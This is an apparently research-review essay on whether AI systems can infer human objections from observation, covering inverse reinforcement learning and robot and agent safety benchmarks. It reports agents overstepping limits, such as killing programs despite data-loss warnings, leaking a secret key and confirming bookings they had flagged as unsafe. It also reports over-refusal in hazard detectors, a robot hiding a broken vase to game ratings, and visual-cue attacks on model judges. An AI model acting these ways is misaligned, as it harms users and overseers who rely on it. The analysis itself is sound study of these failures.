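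Such training doesn't determine what score a model should give a broken vase. The model may ignore the pieces or treat them like any other unfamiliar pattern. Playing the videos backwards doesn't solve this, because a reversed video of Alice baking shows a cake turning back into batter, not someone breaking something. Liang and colleagues make a similar point about dropped objects, which fall when time runs forwards.

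The lack of accidents could be evidence that people are being careful, but only for an observer that considers what they could have done instead. A temporal-distance model compares only recorded frames, so it can't distinguish a vase Alice walked round from one she had no reason to go near.

Adding accidents to the footage wouldn't be enough either, because the labels would be wrong. Suppose Alice drops a glass 20 minutes into her hour of baking. TimeRewarder's target for the two minutes around the accident is 2/60, or about +0.03, the same as for any other two minutes. RynnValue's target goes from 41 minutes left to 39 over those two minutes. If sweeping up the glass delays the cake by five minutes, the target for every earlier frame goes up by five minutes, which doesn't single out the accident. The labels don't use Alice's reaction, even though the video shows it.

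Researchers can correct this by labelling setbacks separately. VLAC-Cut was trained on attempts that included failures and recoveries, with scores that could fall as well as rise. Among the specialised models that used a single camera, it had the best balance between catching setbacks and avoiding false alarms. But it recognised few of the cases where a robot achieved something and then lost it, such as the falling shelf. Labelling also requires somebody to decide what counts as a setback, a judgement that relying on frame order was meant to avoid.

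### Changes that run only one way

Frame order can also show which changes are hard to undo. Vases break, but pieces of pottery don't jump back together, so a video that shows a broken vase before an intact one is probably running backwards. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, used this to detect side effects. They learned a function $h$ that gives each state a number and tends to increase over time:

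$$\max_h\ \mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{T}(h)$$

The second term stops $h$ from growing without limit. If it penalises the squared size of $h$, then the solution for each state is, up to a scaling factor, the probability of being in that state at the end minus the probability of being in it at the start.

Suppose a clumsy robot wanders around a room with a vase that always starts intact and is broken by the end in 60% of runs. Then $h$ is 0.6 for broken and −0.6 for intact, so breaking the vase raises $h$ by 1.2. Suppose the robot also pushes a cushion back and forth between two chairs, and the cushion is equally likely to be on either chair at the start and at the end. Then $h$ is zero for both positions, so moving the cushion doesn't change $h$.

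Rahaman and colleagues trained a neural network version of $h$ on 4,096 runs of an agent moving at random through a small grid, where about half the squares held vases. $h$ stayed level as the agent moved around, but $h$ jumped whenever the agent broke a vase. The jumps were all about the same size, so the network had in effect learned to count broken vases. In the puzzle game Sokoban, $h$ jumped when the agent pushed a box against a wall, which is difficult or impossible to reverse because the agent can't pull boxes.

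They then subtracted a penalty from another agent's reward whenever $h$ jumped. This agent broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often, perhaps partly because some layouts had no clear path. Unlike Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, the penalty doesn't require a model of what would have happened without the agent. It also keeps growing with each broken vase instead of levelling off.

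Anything else that changes steadily can interfere. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, the network used it, and $h$ rose a little at every step. The jumps in $h$ when vases broke were still mostly visible. Many things in a real home also change steadily, such as the fading daylight and the growing pile of dishes.

The learned arrow also depends on who is acting. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of this person at work, broken vases come before whole ones, so $h$ might rise when a vase is repaired. They used random actions to avoid this, since such actions are very unlikely to mend a vase. They add in a footnote that learning $h$ from an expert's behaviour amounts to inverse reinforcement learning.

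Frame order can reflect what people want or what is hard to undo, depending on how the people or robots in the video behave. If they act randomly, it mostly reflects what is hard to undo, but if they act with a purpose, as people in ordinary video do, it reflects a mixture of both. Collecting random behaviour in a real house would mean letting a robot break things, which residents would dislike and which goes beyond passive observation.

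Comparing an arrow of time learned from random behaviour with one learned from people's behaviour might be more useful than relying on either. If random behaviour often breaks vases but people rarely break them, people are probably avoiding it. If people often make cakes but random behaviour never does, people probably want cakes. Rahaman and colleagues didn't test this, and the comparison would still require examples of random behaviour or a good simulator.

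Without such a comparison, irreversibility is a poor guide to what people would object to. Baking a cake can't be undone, while dirty dishes can be washed in a few minutes. If a video covers several days of cooking and washing up, the sink is about as likely to be full at the end as at the start. An arrow of time learned from that video could therefore flag the baked cake as objectionable and miss the dirty dishes.

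### Telling forwards from backwards

If a pretrained model could already predict which changes are hard to undo, a robot wouldn't have to break anything to learn this. One test is to ask vision-language models (VLMs) whether a video is playing forwards or backwards.

In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) used three-second clips from an earlier psychology experiment. They left out movements that look natural in both directions, such as swinging back and forth, and kept 212 clips of things like falling, exploding, cutting and putting objects together. Each clip appeared once forwards and once in reverse.

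People were right 89.2% of the time. Most of the models scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 did best without examples or special settings, at 60.1%. The best result in any setting was 61.1%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning set to low.

Many of the models mostly answered "forwards", and GPT-4o did so for 87% of the clips. People had the same tendency in the original experiment, where they misjudged 39% of reversed clips and only 9% of forward ones, but that experiment included the swinging movements. More frames, worked examples and longer reasoning brought little or no consistent improvement. Matta and colleagues also trained two small models on up to 5,000 labelled clips, and both stayed near 50%.

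All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved so much since then that the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The tests of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on robot videos are more recent, but they measured whether models notice lost progress, which is a different skill.

A model may also do well on ordinary video questions without using the order of the frames. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, shuffled or reversed the frames in eight standard tests and found that a leading open model often did almost as well as it had with the frames in order. In one of their examples, a model described someone unwrapping an object and gave the same description when the video played in the opposite direction.

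Their remedy, ArrowRL, trains a model on both versions of a video. The model earns a reward if its answer for the forward version is close to a correct answer, and a further reward if it differs from its answer for the reversed version:

$$r = \text{sim}(o, o^*) + \alpha\,\big(1 - \text{sim}(o, \tilde{o})\big)$$

Here $o$ is the model's answer, $o^*$ is the correct answer and $\tilde{o}$ is the model's answer for the reversed video. Some questions, such as what colour a vase is, have the same answer in both directions, so the second reward is switched off when $\tilde{o}$ is close to $o^*$.

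The table shows how often three models correctly identified the direction of a video, before and after this training, on two sets of clips.

| Model | ReverseFilm | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 50.0% → 54.2% | 51.6% → 57.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0% → 69.1% | 51.6% → 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0% → 51.4% | 51.6% → 54.8% |

Only one of the three improved much, even though the training included other clips from UCF101. But naming a video's direction and using that information seem to be partly separate skills. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the least on these two tests, yet its strictest score rose from 16.4% to 27.2% on Vinoground, a test of matching videos to descriptions in which order matters.

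## Whether pretrained models already recognise objectionable states and act accordingly

Someone who walks into Alice's room for the first time can tell that she wouldn't want her vase broken without simulating her past or watching her for a week, because they have experience with other people and other vases. Models are pretrained on huge amounts of text, images and video that include many examples of both, so they may already contain much of the information that RLSP and inverse reinforcement learning are designed to infer from scratch.

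A robot that uses such a model could still break the vase. It might not detect the vase, which is a failure of perception. It might detect the vase but have no information about how people feel when vases break, which is a failure of knowledge. Or it might correctly judge that Alice would object and walk through the vase anyway, which is a failure of motivation in the limited sense that the judgement doesn't change what the robot does. It matters which kind of failure is common, because a better camera would help only with perception and more pretraining might do nothing for motivation.

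### Values inside a predictor

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) argues that any model that predicts the human world well enough must contain information about human values somewhere, because what people do depends on what they value. Wentworth doesn't think this is enough by itself. A simulation of every molecule in Alice's body would predict exactly how she would react to finding her vase broken, but it would be very hard to identify the part of the simulation that represents her objection.

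Real models can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise. In Wentworth's example, neural networks trained only to predict often end up with a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary that keeps whatever is relevant to things far away and drops the rest, such as the position of each cell. Trees have this simple representation even though they are a messy product of evolution, as human values are. Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that many kinds of predictive system will end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

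The next step is to get a system to act on that representation. Wentworth imagines training it on data that can only be a proxy for what people want. Suppose people rate a robot's tidying from photographs. A robot that pushes the broken vase behind the sofa gets the same rating as one that never broke it. If the ratings are detailed enough, the system can learn to predict the raters, including their blind spots, and score better in training than it would by using its representation of human values. If the ratings are too poor, training won't favour using that representation at all. Wentworth hopes for data between these extremes, but warns that it may not exist.

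Even if the simple representation exists, Wentworth gives this step only a 10–20% chance of working. Combined with the 70%, that gives the whole path roughly a 10% chance, and perhaps half that in the long run. Wentworth therefore thinks a system is fairly likely to learn what people want but unlikely to be motivated by it, and most expects it to learn to look as if it is doing what people want. Wentworth still thinks the path might be more promising than IRL, because IRL at best learns an approximation of human values, and errors in that approximation could grow as AI systems design their successors.

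Pretraining also involves much more than passive observation. The data includes captions that name what is in a picture, as well as etiquette guides, complaints and stories about broken heirlooms. Developers then usually train the model further on human feedback. In effect, many people have already told the model what they object to. If it protects Alice's vase, that may be good for Alice, but it is weak evidence that a model could learn to protect vases just by observing rooms.

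### Early attempts to extract preferences

In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) tested on a small scale the idea that an agent has to learn about people to achieve its goals. In a simple grid world, an agent earns reward by collecting apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human becomes angry and starts taking them back. The agent can scare the human away with an electric fence, but running the fence reduces its reward at every step. The best strategy is therefore to switch the fence on just before the human gets angry, which requires the agent to track the human's mood.

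Wichers then trained a separate network on only 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human was content. One version received the activations inside the agent's network, and another the image of the grid world. Predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contented state is ranked above a randomly chosen discontented one, so guessing gives 0.5. The version using activations scored 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the one using the image. Even the most informative activation alone reached 0.88.

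To test whether an agent's network helps only because it has learned to process images, Wichers trained another agent that lost nothing when the human took apples. This agent's activations gave 0.79, about the same as the image. So the first agent's advantage seems to have come from having a reason to track the human's anger.

This result is encouraging for objections that get in an agent's way, but less so for Alice's vase, because her robot is like the agent that lost nothing. The result also didn't hold in a follow-up project that used a more complex environment based on the video game Doom. Predictors that used the agent's hidden states did no better than one trained on the game's images, and the team dropped the idea. The method may help only when a preference is hard to learn from the image but not too hard for the agent to learn.

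A more direct approach is to ask people how they feel about what they see and train a model to predict their answers. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues collected videos from Reddit and Instagram and recruited 400 annotators. For one dataset, annotators chose from 27 emotions and rated how strongly the video evoked each one. For another, they saw pairs of videos and judged which video other annotators would find more pleasant.

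The annotators were viewers, though, not the people affected. The sources included forums for failed stunts and badly behaved animals. A clip of a cat pushing a vase off a shelf would probably amuse most viewers and upset the owner. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish what people want from what they choose and from what makes their lives go well. They discourage using the datasets in deployed systems because most of the annotators were American and emotional responses differ between cultures and individuals.

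### Tests of recognition

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models understand social norms in physical situations. It has 1,853 questions about 1,077 video clips, each filmed from the point of view of a person wearing a camera. Each question lists five things the wearer could do next. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wearer has to weigh helping against staying safe. The best answer is to get to dry ground first.

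The top model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the best action and the best reason for it 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. But a model can avoid objections by ruling out the bad actions, without finding the best one. A separate task tests this more closely by having the model select which of the five actions would be sensible. The score is the number of actions that both the model and the annotators accepted, divided by the number that either accepted.

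People scored 85.1% on this task. GPT-4o scored 59.6% with the video and 55.9% with no information about the scene, so most of its score came from general knowledge about what people consider sensible. The video mattered much more on the main task, where it raised GPT-4o's score from 17.7% to 39.8%.

Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 of the tasks and found that over 70% of the errors were failures to reason about norms, such as accepting something people wouldn't or giving the wrong norm priority. Less than 25% were failures of perception. Another experiment also suggests that perception wasn't the main problem. Showing GPT-4o five worked examples from similar situations raised its score on the main task to 49.2%, while random examples raised it only to 41.3%. Better examples wouldn't have helped much if the model couldn't tell what was happening. All of these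 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

A household robot also has to notice danger in time to stop. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous, some from a physics simulator and others from a video generator. Annotators marked when the robot first visibly headed towards danger and when it became too late to intervene. Ideally, an alarm comes after the first mark and at least 0.2 seconds before the second.

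| Model | Raised an alarm | Alarm came before any sign of danger | Alarm came in the ideal window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 38% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 67% | 15% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97% | 54% | 22% |
| HD-Guard | 87% | 25% | 15% |

All percentages are shares of the 438 videos. The high scores in the first column are weak evidence that a model can recognise hazards, because every video contains one and a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%. In two-thirds of the videos, Claude Opus 4.1 raised the alarm before the robot had begun to do anything dangerous. A robot that stopped for every such alarm would complete few of its chores.

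Pu and colleagues found failures of both perception and reasoning. In fast-moving scenes, large models often missed the object that mattered. In scenes where the danger depended on something not yet visible, the model Qwen3-VL-30B had a reasoning failure rate of 45.6%. Their own system, HD-Guard, had no reasoning failures in those scenes. It uses a small model to watch continuously and a version of Qwen3-VL-30B to examine doubtful moments. The larger model seems to have had the relevant knowledge but needed help finding the moment when it applied.

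### What a picture leaves out

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) dealt with false alarms by building scenes in pairs. In one version, a robot has to put a power bank on a tray, and in the other, on a cooktop. The movements are much the same, but only one of the tasks is dangerous. Chen and colleagues asked two vision-language models to judge whether the robot should go ahead.

| Judge | What it received | Dangerous tasks flagged | Safe tasks flagged |
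|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 83% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 92% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 24% | 13% |

Given only an image, the smaller judge flagged everything and the larger one missed about three-quarters of the dangers. These errors were partly due to a lack of information, because the two scenes in a pair share most of their layout and differ mainly in what the robot has been told to do. A photograph of a fork lying near a power strip doesn't show where the fork is going. Adding the image to the text roughly halved the false alarms, so the judges did make some use of the image.

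The larger judge also failed in a way more relevant to heirlooms. Even with both image and text, it flagged none of the tasks that threatened people's property. It allowed a robot to throw away valuables, gave the task a risk score of 0.1 out of 1, and described the act as harmless.

This may be due to the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge. Chen and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the next step "could cause harm", and throwing a ring in the bin doesn't hurt anyone. The model might have answered differently if they had asked whether the owner would mind. A robot that screens its actions for danger will miss many of the things people object to, because most of these aren't dangerous.

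A judge can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. *SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) studied this with instructions that are safe in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, putting the items on a counter into a glass jar is fine if they are sweets, but not if they are laundry pods and the jar is labelled for children. The researchers left the hazard unchanged and added superficial cues, such as coloured circles, a sticker with the word "SAFE", or a sentence telling the model where to look.

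The evaluation measured how often a model refused a dangerous instruction or warned about it, and separately how often it identified the actual hazard. If a model objects to eight out of ten dangerous instructions but names the right hazard in only five, it scores 80% on the first measure and 50% on the second. The first measure alone would not show that the model objected to at least three instructions without identifying the right hazard.

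The cues changed the models' judgements substantially, especially when the prompt told the model to focus on a circle drawn on the image. In one automated attack, a program drew a white circle over the relevant object and red circles over irrelevant things in the background. Attacks of this kind could make models refuse harmless requests. Circling the riskiest objects automatically to help the models brought only limited gains. Hinojosa and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on learned associations, such as red with danger. A robot that refuses to move Alice's vase therefore hasn't necessarily worked out what she would object to.

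### Robots that carry out the harmful version

Chen and colleagues also tested whether robots act on such judgements. They used four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. All four start from models pretrained on images and text. The researchers trained them further on 1,000 demonstrations of harmless tasks, then gave them the harmful versions.

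As the robots got better at the harmless tasks, they also got better at the harmful ones. The strongest model, π0, completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the harmful ones in simulation. It reached the point where harm was imminent in 61% of the harmful attempts, which means many of its failures came from clumsiness rather than caution. On a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and the power switched off, it completed 46% of the harmless tasks and 40% of the harmful ones. It threw away valuables 41% of the time, almost exactly as often as it completed the harmless version of that task.

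Chen and colleagues suggest that training on movements may suppress or bypass what the underlying model has learned about safety. This would be a failure of motivation, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the judges that recognised many of the dangers were separate models, and the robots' own models might never have recognised them.

Chen and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot receives a harmful instruction, approaches the objects and then backs away. On the real arm, the rate of completed harm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss on harmless tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. This suggests that the robots had partly relied on surface patterns to learn which instructions to refuse. Somebody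 also had to list the instructions to refuse in advance, and such a list leaves out objections that people haven't stated.

### Side effects on a computer

Agents that use computers have a similar problem, and they run on more capable models. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Some tasks have added checks for side effects that the main score might not reflect. The eight kinds of check cover leaked passwords and keys, damaged documents, a full disk, unexpected programs left running, and several ways of weakening the computer's security. Some just check that a setting is the same as before, much like an impact penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline.

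One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site but included a file containing a secret key. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free space and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which left the disk full. The second agent had perceived the relevant fact, but the check can't show whether it had also worked out that the owner would mind.

The researchers also found that when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran into obstacles, they sometimes bypassed the visible interface, for example by changing system settings or forcing programs to close. GPT-5.5 did so in 27 of the 108 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 45. One agent repeatedly killed an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. GPT-5.5 also extracted hidden data from applications in 16 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14.

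These counts don't measure how often agents behave objectionably. Many users would be happy for an agent to take a shortcut through an application's hidden interface if the result was right, though few would want it to ignore warnings about unsaved work. Researchers would have to ask users which actions they object to, and ask the agents whether they failed to recognise that users would object or recognised it and acted anyway.

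### Agents that recognise a harm and cause it

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise objectionable states and act accordingly. In one task, a colleague emails the agent to ask it to book a spa session for a client, Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. Mei's record, on a different page, shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself, and no text points out the conflict, so the agent has to notice it before confirming the booking.

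There are 600 such scenarios, each in several versions that differ in one detail. In the harmless version, the water is at 32 °C. In another, the user's instruction states both facts. The website's logs show whether the agent opened the relevant page and what it booked, so nobody has to interpret its behaviour. The results below exclude scenarios where the fact about the person is in an email that the task doesn't require the agent to open.

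| Agent | Harm when the facts are only on screen | Harm when the user states the facts | Harmless version completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high reasoning | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high reasoning | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K3, maximum reasoning | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
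| GPT-6.1 Sol, high reasoning | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely caused the harm, partly through inaction. With high reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful scenarios, so its 0.2% harm rate is weak evidence of caution. But inaction can't explain the result for Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 78% of the harmless bookings and none of the harmful ones. It also stopped in about a fifth of the harmless tasks.

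Zhou and colleagues examined why the other models failed and found that perception was not the main cause. The general-purpose models in the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families opened the page with the crucial fact in at least 99.3% of runs. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the same pages and asked what the pages recorded about the person, the models answered correctly in 84% to 95% of cases.

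The next step was to ask models whether the booking should go ahead. Without reasoning, they answered no in 62% to 73% of the harmful cases, but also in 38% to 44% of the harmless ones. They had read the facts but didn't reliably combine them, which is closer to a failure of knowledge. With reasoning, they answered no in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases and only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones.

Yet when the same reasoning models acted as agents, they caused 18% to 51% of the harms. In 81% to 89% of those cases, when asked, they had said to stop. Many agents wrote down the conflict before going ahead, and one DeepSeek model did so in over 80% of its harmful runs. One agent noted that an MRI scan would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this a potential safety issue and then confirmed the booking.

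Part of this apparent failure of motivation may be forgetting. At each step, the agents received the current screenshot, the two before it, and their earlier replies and actions, but not their earlier reasoning. An agent could therefore read about Mei's pregnancy in an email and work out the conflict, but a few screens later have access to neither the email nor its own conclusion.

Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the last page before it confirmed a booking and asked it whether to go ahead. Its answer was to stop in 29% to 45% of the harmful cases when the crucial fact was in the client record, which was still in front of it, but in only 2% to 14% when the fact was in an email it had read earlier. Just asking the question reduced harmful bookings by 5 percentage points when the model ran without reasoning and by 12 points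 with reasoning.

Forgetting doesn't account for everything, since agents often went ahead with the client record still on the screen.

### Why stating the hazard works

Stating the facts in the user's instruction prevented most of the harm. Zhou et al. tested whether this was because the facts came from the user or because they were in the instruction. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caused the harm in 78% of runs when nobody pointed out the conflict. A warning in the colleague's email reduced this to 58%. When the user quoted the colleague's warning in the instruction, it fell to 14%, and when the user gave the warning directly, it fell to 8%. Where the warning appeared therefore mattered far more than who gave it. However, the agent sees the instruction throughout the task, while the email drops out of its recent screenshots, so this comparison doesn't show that the agent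 gave the email less weight while it could still see it.

The agents were no more careful with limits that had nothing to do with safety. For 47 of the rules, Zhou and colleagues replaced a safety limit with a budget of the same form. For example, a requirement that a client stay below 2,500 metres became a £250 cap on the price of a tour. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the budget in 100% of runs without reasoning and 93% with it. It broke the matching safety limits in 82% and 53% of runs. The agent often broke limits that weren't in its instruction, though somewhat less often when someone's safety was at risk.

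Agents also seldom looked for information. In some scenarios, the fact about the person was in a separate email that the task gave no reason to open. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never opened this email with reasoning off and opened it in 6% of runs with reasoning on, so it caused the harm more than 90% of the time. Eight of the nine runs in which it opened the email ended without the harmful booking. With reasoning on, a newer version of the model opened the email in 48% of runs. It caused the harm in 14% of the runs where it opened the email and in 88% of those where it didn't.

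Developers could tell agents to watch for problems in general. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence asking the agent to check the screen for anything that would make an action unsafe. Harm from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 78% to 56% without reasoning and from 50% to 28% with it, though the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks. Stating the specific hazard had been much more effective, reducing harm to 7% without reasoning and 2% with it.

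## Whether observation can settle what people want

Stating a hazard protects people only if somebody has thought of it. Observation was meant to cover the objections that nobody thinks to state. But even if an observer had watched enough footage of Alice to predict everything she does, it would still have to infer what she wants from what she does, and there is more than one way to do that.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

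Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell raised this problem in the paper that introduced IRL, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called it degeneracy, meaning that many different reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. If Alice can't gain or lose anything, all her options are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). The same is true of any other constant reward.

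Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The resulting reward is simple, but it suits objections poorly because people object to many states.

Treating Alice as Boltzmann-rational rules out the constant reward, since someone with nothing to gain or lose would act at random. Her mistakes also become informative, because she makes the expensive ones less often. But some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to potential shaping, which changes the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$:

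$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay.

Suppose Alice doesn't care about the vase, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let $\Phi$ be $-5$ for states with a broken vase and 0 for all others. Under the new reward, breaking the vase lowers her reward by 4.5 straight away, and every later step with a broken vase raises it by 0.5. After discounting, the later gains add up to exactly 4.5, so she is no better or worse off and behaves as before. An observer couldn't tell whether she was indifferent to the vase or strongly objected to breaking it but had that objection offset by small rewards at every later step.

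In the vase room, the reward depends only on the state, which removes most of this freedom. The lecture note gives an exact condition on the dynamics under which the reward is known up to a constant. The condition holds, for example, in a deterministic room where Alice can always stand still and can reach every state from where she starts. But the observer would need to know how often she takes each action in every state, including states with broken vases that she has taken care to avoid.

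Skalse and colleagues point out that whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Potential shaping doesn't change how a reward ranks different ways of behaving, so a robot with the same dynamics and discount rate as Alice could use either the original reward or the shaped one.

### Behaviour comes from a planner and a reward

All of this assumes that the observer knows how Alice turns her preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer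 already knows $\pi$ and the environment perfectly, so more observation would add nothing.

Their first theorem has a one-line proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, namely one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. If Alice walks round the vase, for example, all of these pairs fit:

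| Planner | Reward | What a robot would do to maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best action | Negative for broken vases | Protect the vase |
| Chooses the worst action | Positive for broken vases | Break the vase |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | Nothing in particular |
| Chooses whatever pays most right now | Positive for whatever Alice does | Copy Alice |

Watching Alice in other places doesn't help settle what she wants. If she takes the shortest route wherever there is no vase, she may dislike walking and choose well, or she may like walking and choose badly.

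The robot also can't choose a behaviour that guarantees low regret, which is the difference between the most reward it could have earned and the reward it earns. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible for any behaviour and any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the data equally well, doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The last two pairs in the table need only that program and a few extra lines,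 so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in the correct pair also produces a pair with almost the same complexity and exactly the opposite reward.

They also argue that the correct pair is longer than the simplest ones, because it has to specify how Alice's choices fall short of her preferences. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such effects and their exact sizes. This part of the argument is a conjecture. They prove the results about the shortest pairs and the opposite reward, but only for programming languages in which simple operations such as negation have short programs.

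The reason nobody believes that Alice always chooses the worst option doesn't come from watching her. In the earlier example, after three trips between two doors, an intact vase was about 20 times as likely if Alice cares about it as if she is indifferent. That assumed she tends to choose better options. If the robot thought it equally likely that she tends, to the same degree, to choose worse ones, the two possibilities would cancel out, because an indifferent Alice of the second kind would tend to take the detour for being longer. The ratio would then be 1 after any number of trips. If the robot is instead 99% sure that she tends to choose better options, the ratio is about 17 after three trips and rises with more trips, but never exceeds 99.

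### What assumptions can add

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that come from neither simplicity nor observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them would let an observer infer the rest from data.

One option is to allow for particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred such biases together with people's preferences. An observer that allows for short-term planning can explain why Alice puts the biscuits on a high shelf and later climbs up to get them, which is much harder to explain through preferences and random slips alone. Another approach starts with a planner that is rational apart from random mistakes, then adjusts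 it to fit the person's behaviour.

People's assumptions about rationality differ, though. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A pretrained model has probably learned many of these assumptions from what people write about each other, but if it uses them, it is relying on what people have said as well as what they have done.

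Evidence from several environments can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a person's choices include the kind of randomness that RLSP assumes, an observer can recover her reward up to a constant from her behaviour under two different discount rates, or in environments that differ enough. In the example with the odd reward, someone with a discount rate of 0.5 would lose 4.5 by breaking the vase and gain only 0.5 afterwards. She would go out of her way to avoid breaking it, while an indifferent person with the same discount rate wouldn't. But the observer still has to assume the right kind of planner, because an Alice who always chooses the worst action under the opposite reward would behave the same in every environment as one who always chooses the best action under the original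 reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on a detailed model of people's mistakes. For each person, someone specifies a limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method then keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits.

Suppose each extra step carries a penalty of 1, and a broken vase carries an unknown penalty $w$, which is the same for everyone in the house. Alice takes three extra steps to avoid the vase, and the declared limit on how far her choice can fall short of her best option is 0.5. If $w$ were 2, walking through the vase would have been better by 1, which exceeds her limit, so $w$ must be at least 2.5. Her flatmate, whose limit is 1, walks through it to save six steps, so $w$ can't be more than 7. The robot can now infer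 that $w$ is between 2.5 and 7.

Each additional person can only narrow the range. Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover the rewards that make the truly best behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to behaving that way. The proof requires that the limits are correct and that the people, between them, behave in enough different ways. If Alice took the long way round because she was on the phone, a limit of 0.5 may be wrong, and the method could exclude the correct value of $w$.

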